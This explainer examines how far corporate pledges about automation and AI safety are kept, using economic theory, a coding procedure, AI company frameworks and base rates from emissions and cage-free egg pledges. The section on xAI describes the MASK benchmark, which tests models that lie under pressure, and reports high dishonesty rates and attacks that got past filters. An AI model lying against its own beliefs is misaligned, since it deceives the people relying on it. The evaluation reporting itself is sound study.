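# How reliable are corporate public commitments about the pace and limits of automation

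## What companies promise about automation, and why

Automation means giving machines or software work that people used to do. Companies that build or buy automated systems often announce how fast they will automate and where they will stop. For example, a carmaker names the year its cars will drive themselves, a port operator assures dockworkers that new cranes will not eliminate their jobs, or a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) promises to test each model before selling it. Here, "pledge" means any such statement, whether it comes in a press release, a remark to shareholders, a company policy or a document that chief executives sign at the White House.

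Few pledges are legally binding in themselves, but people plan around them. A legislature may delay a bill because an industry has promised to regulate itself, and a truck driver deciding whether to retrain may rely on the schedules that driverless truck makers announce.

### Four kinds of pledge

A dated target is a pledge that an automated system will be in use, or reach a given scale, by a stated date. Tesla's series of dates for a self-driving car is the best-known case. OpenAI set a target for automating research itself. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said "we think it is plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a real AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI announced on schedule that it had its intern, as Chen reported in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). The company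 judged the result itself, and it defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

A limit is a pledge not to automate, deploy, train or sell beyond a stated point. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pledged to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. That limit was also an if-then commitment, because it would apply only if a stated condition was met.

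A process promise commits a company to a step, such as running a test or publishing a report, whatever the result. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) made several such promises in December 2026. Each agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). A company can keep such promises in full and still release a dangerous product. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O’Brien, notes this gap in the pledges that AI companies gave the White House in 2023: the companies promised to have testers attack their models in search of flaws, but did not explain how the findings would affect the decision to release.

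Promises about jobs can be targets ("we will create 5,000 posts") or limits ("no one will lose a job to a robot"), but they belong in a separate category because employment depends on sales, wages and staff turnover as well as on machines. For example, a hypothetical warehouse has 1,000 workers, 300 of whom leave in an ordinary year. Its owner can promise that robots will cause no dismissals, keep that promise, and still employ only 700 people a year later by not replacing those who leave.

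Some statements only loosely count as promises about automation. In December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, published a set of AI principles, announced in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others helped to develop them. The principles call for AI to serve people and the environment and for humans to remain responsible for the most consequential decisions. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) adds that they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. They are so broad that it is hard to imagine an event that would plainly break one, and therefore hard to credit anyone with keeping one.

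### Late targets and eroded limits

Dated targets usually fail because the product is late. A company that names an early date can use it to raise money and sign up customers immediately, while the embarrassment of missing it is years away. Its managers may sincerely believe the date, since optimists are more likely to start such projects. When the date arrives and the product is not ready, the company usually still wants to build it but lacks the ability.

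With a limit, by contrast, the company is able to keep its promise but may no longer want to when the time comes. Announcing a limit requires almost no sacrifice at first, because no product is close to reaching it. Once a machine or a model does reach it, stopping means giving up revenue, perhaps while a rival goes ahead. Economists call the general problem time inconsistency: a plan that was best when someone made it is no longer best when the time comes to act.

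Companies usually weaken their commitments gradually, which tends to attract less attention than missing a deadline. Managers can raise a threshold, change "will" to "aim to", or leave a paragraph out of the next version of a policy. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) reported on an outside review that found the leading AI companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols".

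Missing a target date leaves less automation than a company announced, while eroding a limit allows more. Someone who takes every pledge at face value will expect driverless cars too early and also count on restraint that has lapsed. General cynicism does not fix this, because doubts about a company's engineering are a reason to distrust its dates but hardly a reason to distrust its limits. Fast technical progress helps companies meet targets but makes limits harder to keep. The progress that let OpenAI meet its September date also brings AI models sooner to the points at which their developers promised to hold back.

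Process promises have their own weakness, which is that they commit companies to little. The six companies must hire their auditors by the end of December, but Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A board committee would review compliance, but the companies promised only to "aim" for it to meet by 31 January 2027.

### Who hears a pledge, and what the company gains

Investors are the natural audience for dated targets. A company that says it will automate a costly task within two years is asking for a share price, or a loan, that reflects savings it hasn't yet made. Customers also care about these targets, because a firm choosing a supplier wants to know what that supplier will offer next year. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We now have an AI research intern’* that Altman shared the news of the research intern at OpenAI's conference for outside software developers.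 Those developers decide whose models to build their products on.

Promises about limits and process interest regulators and legislators most. A company that makes them hopes to gain time, a say in the rules, or freedom from rules. The December deadlines add detail to the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, an accord from September 2026 ("frontier" AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which President Trump opposes and Congress is stuck on.

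Workers and their unions want to know what will happen to jobs. They are more likely to help install machines, and less likely to strike, if they believe the machines will not displace them. Recruits are a smaller audience but expensive to lose. Engineers who have many job options may choose the employer that promises the most ambitious project, or the most careful one.

Investors like to hear that automation will come quickly and save a lot of labour, while workers would rather hear that it will come slowly and save very little. A company may be tempted to stress one story in its shareholder letter and the other when talking to staff, and it can do so without telling an outright lie to either group. Comparing the two accounts is an easy way to check both. The tone can shift even within a single document. By Duball's account, Anthropic advertised its lucrative promise in the prospectus for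 its share offering and also warned there of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

### Cheap talk and credible commitment

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines the economics term in its title as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages" that may affect what the listener believes. It argues that such talk is sometimes perfectly informative, depending on what the speaker wants.

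In their example, an employer must place a worker, Sally, in either a demanding job or an easy one, and only Sally knows how able she is. If she would be happiest in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can simply ask her. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it regardless, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it. The employer then learns nothing from her claim, although the same claim would have been informative in the first case.

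A middle case, where the two sides partly share interests, matters for dated targets. Suppose Sally wants the employer to think she is somewhat more able than she is, but not so able that she gets a job she can't do. The employer might subtract a fixed amount from whatever she claims, but if she expects that, she will add the same amount to her claim. Precise claims then stop being informative. Rough ones can still be informative, because moving up a whole category may be too big an exaggeration to benefit her. By the same reasoning, when a company gains by sounding early, "some time in the next few years" may be informative, while "by June" adds little more.

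Farrell and Rabin suggest three questions about a speaker's statement of intent. If the speaker means to do it, would they want listeners to believe so? If they don't mean to do it, would they want listeners to believe it anyway? And does being believed give them a reason to follow through? A dated target does badly on the second question, because a company that privately expects to be late still gains from announcing an early date. It does better on the third, because belief brings in money and customers, which help the company build what it promised. A costly limit can do badly on both. A company that intends to break the limit would like regulators to believe it won't, and once they relax, breaking it becomes easier.

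Promises between rivals are even harder to make credible. Farrell and Rabin illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma in which two partners on a joint project each choose high or low effort. If both work hard they get 7 each, and if both slack they get 6 each. If only one works hard, the slacker gets 8 and the worker 5. Each partner does better by slacking whatever the other does, so "I will work hard if you will" is not credible, even though both would gain if it were true. Two AI developers have the same incentives if each would accept a joint slowdown but would profit most from racing while the other waits. Farrell and Rabin add that people lie less than the theory predicts, and that in experiments with moderate stakes many cooperate as long as the other side does. It is unclear whether this carries over to companies with billions of dollars at stake.

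A credible commitment is a promise that the listener has good reason to expect the speaker to keep. In *Institutions and Credible Commitment*, the economic historian Douglass North borrows the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle's distinction between commitments the speaker will still want to keep when the time comes and commitments the speaker will then be unable to break. The usual example of the second kind is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast before the ship passed the Sirens.

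North applies this to a ruler who promises to let subjects keep part of what they produce. The promise makes everyone richer, since people work harder for themselves, but the ruler can still seize the proceeds later. Two remedies are to keep the promise in the ruler's interest and to give the subjects' representatives real power. North also notes that rulers break such promises when a war or fiscal crisis makes immediate revenue matter more to them than future income. A company that is short of cash, or fears a rival is about to overtake it, has a similar incentive to abandon the limits it promised.

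### Voluntary pledge, contract and legal duty

If a company changes its mind about a purely voluntary pledge, nobody can force it to keep the pledge. Critics can complain, customers can leave and employees can resign. Trump called the September accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

A contract gives a particular party the right to enforce it. If a port operator signs an agreement with a union not to install driverless cranes for six years, the union can go to a court or an arbitrator if the operator installs them anyway. But the parties can also renegotiate, and outsiders who liked the agreement usually have no say. A legal duty comes from the state and applies whether or not the company agreed to it. For example, regulators can investigate and fine companies under the European Union's AI Act.

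Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, list what can go wrong when there is no penalty for breaking a voluntary commitment. A company may decline to take part, claim to take part but change nothing, do only part of what it promised, or act in a way that outsiders can't confirm. Even a company with good intentions may fall short, because some steps require suppliers and competitors to act too, and a voluntary measure is less likely to get them to do so. Wang and colleagues also argue that voluntary commitments have advantages, since they let companies try different methods, pursue goals other than minimising legal risk, and follow one approach across countries with different laws.

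Legal requirements do not always last longer than voluntary pledges. The Biden administration's executive order on AI imposed mandatory requirements, but a later administration rescinded it, while the voluntary pledges of 2023 stayed in place. The categories can also overlap, since a false public statement may break consumer or securities law even when the promise was voluntary.

### Publicity or influence?

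Some people who have watched many of these announcements think pledges are mostly publicity. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the "illusion" of significant action at a company that has changed nothing. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, responded to the September accord by saying that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. On this view, a pledge may be worse than no pledge, because it reduces the pressure on legislators to act.

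The other camp thinks that pledges change conduct, though slowly and indirectly. Journalists and rivals can hold a company to its public promise, and its staff come to expect the promised behaviour. Lawmakers who need a starting text may use one that industry has already accepted. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said of the September accord that "this is a start". Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, with questions still open, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*.

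There is some evidence for the second camp. The September accord contained four commitments and no dates, and the companies added dates within about ten weeks. But the dates came out of a meeting with a White House task force, so government pressure may explain them better than concern for reputation. The evidence on staff is less encouraging. According to Duball's summary of a *New York Times* report, OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before the breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and the company ignored them.

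Ee and O'Brien wrote in 2023 that it was unclear whether that year's pledges would become a basis for later regulation or an obstacle to it. They also thought the pledges carried more weight because four of the seven companies launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, five days later. But founding such a body takes longer than five days, so the companies had probably planned it already. If so, the pledges announced a course of action more than they caused it.

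Most of the evidence on both sides is hard to interpret because a company may keep a promise either because it made the promise or because it was going to do the same thing anyway. The pledge has an added effect only in the first case. Anyone who has to act on an announcement, such as a union negotiator, an investor or a legislator, therefore needs to know both how likely the company is to keep its pledge and how much of the promised conduct would have happened without it.

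## Turning a public statement into a claim that can be checked

Estimating how likely a company is to keep a pledge requires first deciding what would count as keeping it. Companies rarely specify this in their announcements. A policy may state a firm commitment and then make an exception to it pages later, and the meaning of a pledge can depend largely on an undefined word such as "deployment" or "material". An outsider can use the procedure below to turn a statement into a claim that can be checked, and it works best when followed before looking at what the company did next.

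### The procedure

1. Save the exact wording, with its date and version. News reports paraphrase, and companies rewrite. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the Grok models, issued four versions of its safety framework between February 2025 and June 2026. (A safety framework is an AI company's published document on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.)

2. Work out who made the promise. Google DeepMind, in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), recommends very strong security for any model that could do the work of Google's own AI researchers, but stresses that the whole field must adopt it. That is advice to an industry, and nobody should record it as a promise by Google.

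3. Find the threshold, the deadline and the condition, meaning the event that makes the pledge start to bind. Many pledges lack at least one of these. Note the verb too, since "we will" promises more than "we aim to" or "we may".

4. List the words that the company left undefined. For example, xAI (2025) set a rule that its systems should answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries" about biology and chemistry, but did not specify whether this included queries disguised to get past its safeguards. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), one of its filters missed 3% of plain biology requests and 20% of those that came with an attack on the filter. The filter is only one safeguard, so these figures don't settle whether xAI met its rule, but they do show how much the missing detail matters. Undefined wording was also behind the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model, which Fortune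 (2026) reported.

5. Find the clause on revision, and any exceptions. Most frameworks have both.

6. Write down what would count as a breach. One sentence is enough if it names an event that outsiders could observe, the evidence that would reveal it, and the period in which it counts. Someone who already knows what happened will be tempted to read the vague words to fit. If two people write this sentence separately and disagree, they have found the vague part of the pledge.

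Sometimes the sixth step fails because no observable event would plainly break the pledge, as with the Ditchley principles. That failure is still a finding, and the pledge goes in the last row of this table.

| Outcome | Definition |
|---|---|
| Kept | The company did what it promised, on time, under the wording in force. |
| Kept late | The company did all of what it promised, but after the deadline. |
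| Narrowed | After the pledge began to bind, the company reduced what it covers but left part of it standing. |
| Revised before it applied | The company weakened, postponed or withdrew the pledge before its deadline arrived or its condition came true. |
| Dropped | After the pledge began to bind, the company withdrew it. |
| Broken | While the pledge was binding, the company did what it had promised not to do, or failed to do what it had promised. |
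| Cannot be judged | The wording is too vague, or the public evidence too thin, to choose between the other outcomes. |

When a company misses a target, its pledge counts as broken until the company delivers, and as kept late after that. In its draft framework of February 2025, xAI (2025) planned to publish an updated version "within three months". It published one on 20 August, after six months, so the pledge was kept late. A pledge that applies repeatedly, such as a rule for every new model, needs a separate code for each occasion.

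### Is an early revision a breach?

Suppose a researcher collects ten limits and finds that companies kept four, broke two and revised four before those limits applied. The companies kept 80% of their limits if the revisions count as kept, 40% if they count as broken, and 67% (four of six) if they are left out. This one coding decision can double an industry's apparent reliability, so revised limits need their own category.

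Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, treats changing the rules as a kind of failure, alongside evading and ignoring them. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, and objects that nothing stops a company from weakening a commitment once it becomes inconvenient. This argument is strongest for limits, because a company that revises a limit whenever a product comes close to it never holds a product back, yet still benefits from any trust the promise earned.

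Companies can reply that they never promised a fixed rule. xAI wrote that it would "continuously review and adjust" its framework, and Google DeepMind wrote that it expected its own to change substantially as research advanced. A company that discovers its test measures the wrong thing should replace the test. Doing so openly lets critics object before anything happens. If every such change counted as a breach, companies would have a reason to write vaguer pledges or none at all.

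A company that openly revises a limit under a published revision clause hasn't broken a promise in the ordinary sense. But a legislator who shelved a bill because of the limit is no better off than if the company had broken it, and should count the revision as a failure when deciding how much to rely on the next limit. The coder should also record how close the condition was to being met when the company made the change, and whether the change loosened or tightened the rule. These questions arise most clearly in the successive versions of Anthropic's policy.

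### xAI's honesty threshold

In its framework of 20 August 2025, xAI set "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" as a criterion for deploying a system. MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressured to lie.

Testers first put the model in a situation that rewards a false answer. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a potential visitor asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. To find out what the model believes, the testers ask the same question in a separate conversation without that pressure. They then compare the answers. xAI calculates the dishonesty rate as the share of questions on which the model has consistent beliefs and explicitly contradicts them. Dodging the question does not count as lying, so a model with a dishonesty rate of 49% did not necessarily tell the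 truth the other 51% of the time.

A breach sentence for this pledge might read: "xAI deploys a model that scores 50% or more on MASK, by xAI's own measurement, while this wording is in force." On 26 August, six days after the date on the framework, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gave that model's dishonesty rate as 71.9%. (A model card is a document that a developer publishes about a model's design, uses and test results.)

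Gallagher summarises xAI's defence as a claim that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding, but xAI did not mention the threshold in the card. It wrote that the results did "not currently pose serious concerns" because the model was for "agentic" coding, in which a model works through a programming task using tools, and it did not expect many people to use the model as a general assistant. xAI also argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, and that safety training might partly explain the high score, because the training taught the model to answer any query without a clear prohibited purpose.

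xAI's defence has some merit as an argument about risk. xAI ran MASK outside the coding tools that most customers would use, so the score may be a poor guide to how the model behaves inside them. Gallagher answers that the danger of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater when it acts as an agent. But the defence fails as a reading of the rule, because the criterion covered "system deployment" and had no exemption for coding models. xAI also acknowledged in the same card that customers could use the model for general chat, and gave this as its reason for running the test. When xAI (2025) reissued the framework that December, it repeated the threshold word for word and added no exemption.

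xAI had a better defence that it did not use. Near the end of the August framework it wrote that, for some types of release, the expected benefits might outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identified. Someone who gives this clause full weight could code the case as "cannot be judged". But no score could then ever breach the threshold, which would make it a factor to consider and hardly a limit at all. xAI also never announced that it was making an exception or explained which benefits justified one. "Broken" is the better code. The Information, a technology news site, likewise reported the release as a violation. It quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, as concerned that xAI was "trying to do so quietly".

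In its launch announcement, xAI said it had released the model a week earlier under the codename "sonic", so the model was first used close to the date of the framework and possibly before it. This doesn't change the code, because xAI kept offering the model after the rule took effect.

The table shows how the same pledge fared afterwards.

| Release or document | Dishonesty rate | Code |
|---|---|---|
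| Grok Code Fast 1 (August 2025) | 71.9% | Broken |
| Grok 4.1, with and without reasoning (November 2025) | 49% and 46% | Kept |
| Grok 4.20, single agent (April 2026) | 27%, on a modified test | Kept, if the modified test is comparable |
| Grok 4.20, several agents working together (April 2026) | None reported | Cannot be judged |
| New framework (June 2026) | No threshold | Dropped |

Grok 4.1 scored 49%, one percentage point under the limit and worse than the older Grok 4, which scored 43%. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample of those that testers might have asked, the margin of error near 50% is about three points either way (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.031). The 49% is statistically indistinguishable from the limit, while 71.9% is far above it. The pledge includes no margin of error, so a score of 49% still counts as keeping it. Gallagher mislabels the 49% as an "honesty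 rate", an error that can be confirmed in the company's own table.

Grok 4 Fast probably also broke the rule. *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in Microsoft's catalogue of AI models, lists the model's rate as 47% when it reasons before answering and 63% when it does not. xAI's rule made no exception for either mode.

The 2026 results are harder to interpret. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a score on "a modified version" of MASK without describing the changes, and compares it with the 43% that xAI had earlier reported for Grok 4. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the changes to the test. xAI gave no score for the multi-agent version of the model because the test's instructions interfere with those of the individual agents, but it still offered that version to the public.

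In June, xAI (2026) replaced the framework with one that omits MASK and the numerical threshold. The company now promises to go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. The threshold had applied to every release since August 2025, so its removal counts as "dropped" rather than "revised before it applied".

### Google's "material increase in performance"

Google's pledge has no number to check. In version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, Google DeepMind promised a risk assessment for the first external release of each new frontier model, and another for any later version with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The assessment examines whether the model is nearing a "critical capability level", at which it could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon.

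Google did not define "material" or specify which earlier version to measure the increase from. It also did not state outright that it must finish assessing an update before releasing it. It wrote that it conducts parts of its risk assessment before and after deployment, but it also uses these assessments to decide whether a model is safe enough to deploy, which implies that the main part happens before deployment. It did not promise in the framework to publish the results.

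On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult reasoning (9to5Google, 2026). Google called this a "major upgrade" in its announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, but the size of the improvement varied widely between tests. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Its rating on competitive programming problems was 3,455, against 2,512. On a test of reasoning about images and text, it scored 81.5%, against 81.0%, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think for complex science and engineering*. None of these tests measures danger directly.

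Gallagher asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When Gallagher followed up, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that the upgraded Deep Think was a way of running that new model. He adds that Google corrected its first statement, now saying that the framework did not require a new assessment but that it had done extra testing anyway and would share it soon.

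Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) partly supports these answers. Google built Gemini 3.1 Pro on Gemini 3 Pro, so the first answer was more incomplete than baseless. The card also reports a full evaluation under the framework, mostly in Deep Think mode. The model reached no critical level, but it improved in areas the framework covers. It averaged 1.27 on a set of AI research tasks, where 1 represents human performance, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. It also almost always passed three situational awareness tests that no earlier model had solved consistently. Google dates these results only to "February, 2026", so outsiders can't tell whether Google finished the evaluation before the update reached customers on 12 February.

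Google's weakest answer is that the framework required no assessment. Google had treated earlier versions of Deep Think as needing their own safety work. It published a separate *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), and The Decoder reported that the card described a comprehensive review under the framework. When Google launched Gemini 3, it announced in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that safety testers would get Deep Think before subscribers did.

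Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, defended Google at the time, in remarks quoted by Mowshowitz. Brown argued that a model's ability depends on how much computing power a user devotes to each question, and that anyone willing to spend enough could already outperform Deep Think by building a system around existing models. On that view, developers should test each model with large amounts of computing power from the start, and a mode such as Deep Think would then add little new risk. Mowshowitz replied that making such a system cheap and easy to use itself increases what a malicious user can do. Both assumed that Deep Think still ran on the old model, so Brown's argument applied to much less of the case once Google had revealed a new one.

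The increase was material on any ordinary reading, and Google carried out an assessment. Whether it did so in time is unknown, so the case is classed as "cannot be judged", leaning towards kept. A dated record of the tests would show whether Google met the pledge. Critics could fairly object to the week without published results, but the delay did not breach this pledge because Google had set no deadline for publication.

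Google later changed the rule in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026. A material increase in performance now triggers a new assessment only if Google also believes that the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. In version 3.0, this concern was the explanation for the rule, but now it is a second condition. Google can therefore accept that performance rose materially and still decide that no full assessment is necessary. The list of changes includes "more detail on our risk management process" but does not mention the new condition specifically. The code for this change is "narrowed". It applies only to this pledge, because version 3.1 also added a set of lower warning levels and raised the recommended security for several kinds of dangerous capability.

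## Finding a starting rate: how often pledges are kept in other industries

A starting rate is the share of similar past pledges that companies kept. It is a first estimate of how likely a new pledge is to be kept, made before anyone looks at the company, its product or its reasons. Starting with this rate guards against giving too much weight to persuasive details, such as a confident chief executive or a working prototype, which many companies that missed their dates also had.

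Too few automation pledges have come due to provide a reliable starting rate. They also range from robotaxis to rules about biological weapons, so any group of similar pledges is tiny. In a group of five, a single outcome changes the rate by 20 percentage points. Companies in other industries have made hundreds of comparable pledges, and researchers have counted how many were kept.

A good comparison group comes from a list of pledges compiled before the outcomes were clear, because a list compiled afterwards from news reports will contain too many scandals. The deadlines must also have passed. The industry matters less than the cost of keeping the pledge and whether the necessary technology already exists. A supermarket that promises to stop selling the cheaper kind of egg is like a company that promises not to automate a task, since both give up a saving that their competitors may take.

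### Emissions targets that ended in 2020

The most careful count is in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025), which followed 1,041 firms with targets to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. Of these firms, 633 (60.8%) achieved their targets, 88 (8.5%) failed, and 320 (30.7%) had targets that disappeared.

The data came from CDP, which surveys companies about their climate impact each year. Jiang and colleagues kept only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of a firm's emissions from its own operations or its purchased energy. A target counted as achieved if the firm itself reported reaching it, and as failed if the firm was still reporting on it in 2021 but had not reached it. A target "disappeared" if the firm stopped mentioning it before 2021, while it was still unfinished, but kept answering CDP's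 survey.

Finnair, for example, did not mention its 2020 target in its financial statements when that year arrived, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). By then the airline had set new targets for 2025 and 2045.

The firms graded themselves, but those that claimed success had cut their emissions by more than those that admitted failure, so the grades are at least somewhat informative. The 61% probably still overstates somewhat how often firms keep such pledges. A firm that met one target and silently dropped another counted as a success, and firms with 2020 targets already had better environmental records than others in the survey. The pandemic may also have helped some firms meet their targets by reducing their activity in the final year.

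Easy targets may also have raised the rate. The average target was a cut of about 24%. Jiang and colleagues found that more ambitious targets were no more likely to fail, so excessive ambition does not explain the failures, but many of the targets that were met could still have been easy. Companies met their targets most often in industries such as finance and health care, which have relatively little carbon to cut, and least often in materials and energy.

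### How to count pledges that disappear

Only two energy firms failed their targets. Anyone who counted admitted failures alone would think the industry very reliable, but about 39% of energy firms had targets that disappeared. The treatment of these cases changes the result for the whole sample:

| Treatment of the 320 vanished targets | Calculation | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 633 ÷ (633 + 88) | 88% |
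| Count them all as failures | 633 ÷ 1,041 | 61% |
| Estimate how many firms met them anyway | (633 + 118) ÷ 1,041 | 72% |

The 118 in the last row is an estimate. Some of the 320 firms that stopped mentioning their targets had pledged to reach a fixed quantity of emissions, so Jiang and colleagues could compare those targets with the firms' 2020 emissions. They found that 63.2% of these firms would have missed their targets. If the rest were similar, 36.8% of the 320 firms, or about 118, met theirs.

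Leaving out the vanished targets is the worst of these choices, because the firms that dropped them were more likely to have been behind schedule. But counting every vanished target as a failure is too harsh, because some firms replaced theirs with a more ambitious one, and as a group the firms that dropped targets cut emissions about as much as the successful firms did. The best estimate of how often the promised cut happened is 72%, though 61% is the better figure for someone who also needs the company to report the result.

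A researcher can code a single pledge the same way, using outside evidence of what the company did. If the company has said nothing and there is no such evidence, the code is "cannot be judged". A researcher calculating a rate should report it twice, once counting these pledges as failures and once leaving them out.

Firms have good reason to drop a target quietly. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that missed their targets, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure. The media covered three of the 88 failures. Announcing a target had improved firms' environmental ratings and press coverage, but missing it had no measurable effect on share prices. FedEx and Kraft Heinz, whose failures did make headlines, saw their shares fall by about 4% and 6% relative to what the market would predict. Both had admitted missing their targets, so the firms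 penalised were ones that had been candid, though two cases are weak evidence.

A larger group of targets will come due in 2030. Jones (2026) reports in *Emission Impossible* that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025, and considers many of the targets at risk.

### Cage-free eggs

*Crunch time for cage-free* (Bollard and Buckland, 2025) counts more than 2,700 companies that have promised to stop using eggs from caged hens. Each pledge starts as a dated target but works like a limit after its deadline, because the company must permanently do without the cheaper eggs.

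The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal welfare groups, tracks whether companies keep their cage-free egg pledges. By July 2025, companies had fulfilled 92% of the pledges with deadlines of 2024 or earlier (Sarfas, 2025, *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*). That count covered 1,147 companies (Food Processing, *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*).

By 2 February 2026, the rate had fallen to 64% for pledges due before 2026, according to *Tactics In Practice* (2026), an analysis by Andrea Polanco for the research group Faunalytics. The drop came from a large batch of pledges due in 2025, which made up almost 40% of the total, according to Food Turkey (2024). If that batch was about half of the later count, and the older pledges stayed at 92%, companies had fulfilled only about 36% of the pledges due in 2025 (0.5 × 92% + 0.5 × 36% = 64%). This figure is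 rough because the two groups may have counted pledges differently, and some companies had probably not yet published their results for 2025.

The fall shows that early results can mislead. Companies that can switch easily are likely to choose early deadlines, so the first outcomes in any group of pledges will tend to look better than later ones. The count also gives a small restaurant chain the same weight as Walmart, which was among the large retailers that backed away from their pledges.

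Companies that retreated blamed weak demand, high prices and short supply. Walmart wrote that its customers and suppliers "have not kept pace" with its aspiration. Bollard and Buckland dispute the argument about prices. They estimate that a dozen cage-free eggs cost American producers 19 cents more than caged ones, but found Target charging $1.70 more for them in Chicago. In Michigan, which bans the sale of caged eggs, Target sold cage-free eggs for $2.99, the price of its caged eggs in Chicago. Bollard and Buckland worked for Open Philanthropy, a funder of farm animal welfare projects, so they are not neutral. Still, their comparison suggests that some retailers could have kept the pledge and chose not to.

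Laws make the success stories harder to interpret. Faunalytics points out that ten American states have restricted cages or the sale of caged eggs, and that the European Union banned the most basic cages in 2012. Some companies therefore kept a promise to do what the law already required, at least in part of their business.

The same companies often did much worse where the law did not help and supply was limited. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release about a campaign, lists ten international companies that promised to use only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025 and have not confirmed doing so in Asia. The hotel group IHG reported that 99.2% of its American hotels met its commitment, but none of its hotels in Greater China did. Kraft Heinz now promises cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe, so its pledge counts as "narrowed", and Sodexo has set deadlines as late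 as 2035 in some countries. In China, most businesses that promised cage-free eggs by 2025 have not delivered, according to Mukha's *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China* (2026).

In Polanco's analysis, companies had fulfilled only 6% of their Better Chicken Commitments, which are pledges to meet welfare standards for chickens raised for meat. These standards require slower-growing breeds and more space, which costs more than buying different eggs. Cost is the most likely reason for the gap between 64% and 6%, which is so wide that a single rate for animal welfare pledges would be close to meaningless.

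### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry created its Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the industry's trade association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The members were promising to follow certain processes. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction" of waste but let each company decide how much.

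*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members became cleaner faster than other chemical companies. The study used the reports on toxic emissions that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. It weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

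Members did not improve faster than non-members. They improved more slowly in the simpler comparisons, but the difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. Members were also already dirtier than their peers when they joined, although they may just have reported their emissions more fully. Meanwhile, the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. A member could truthfully have advertised a large reduction since joining, and only the comparison with non-members shows that the programme probably did not cause it.

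King and Lenox blamed the lack of penalties. Companies assessed their own progress, nobody outside had to check it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to such criticism by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification. From 2005, members had to obtain outside certification.

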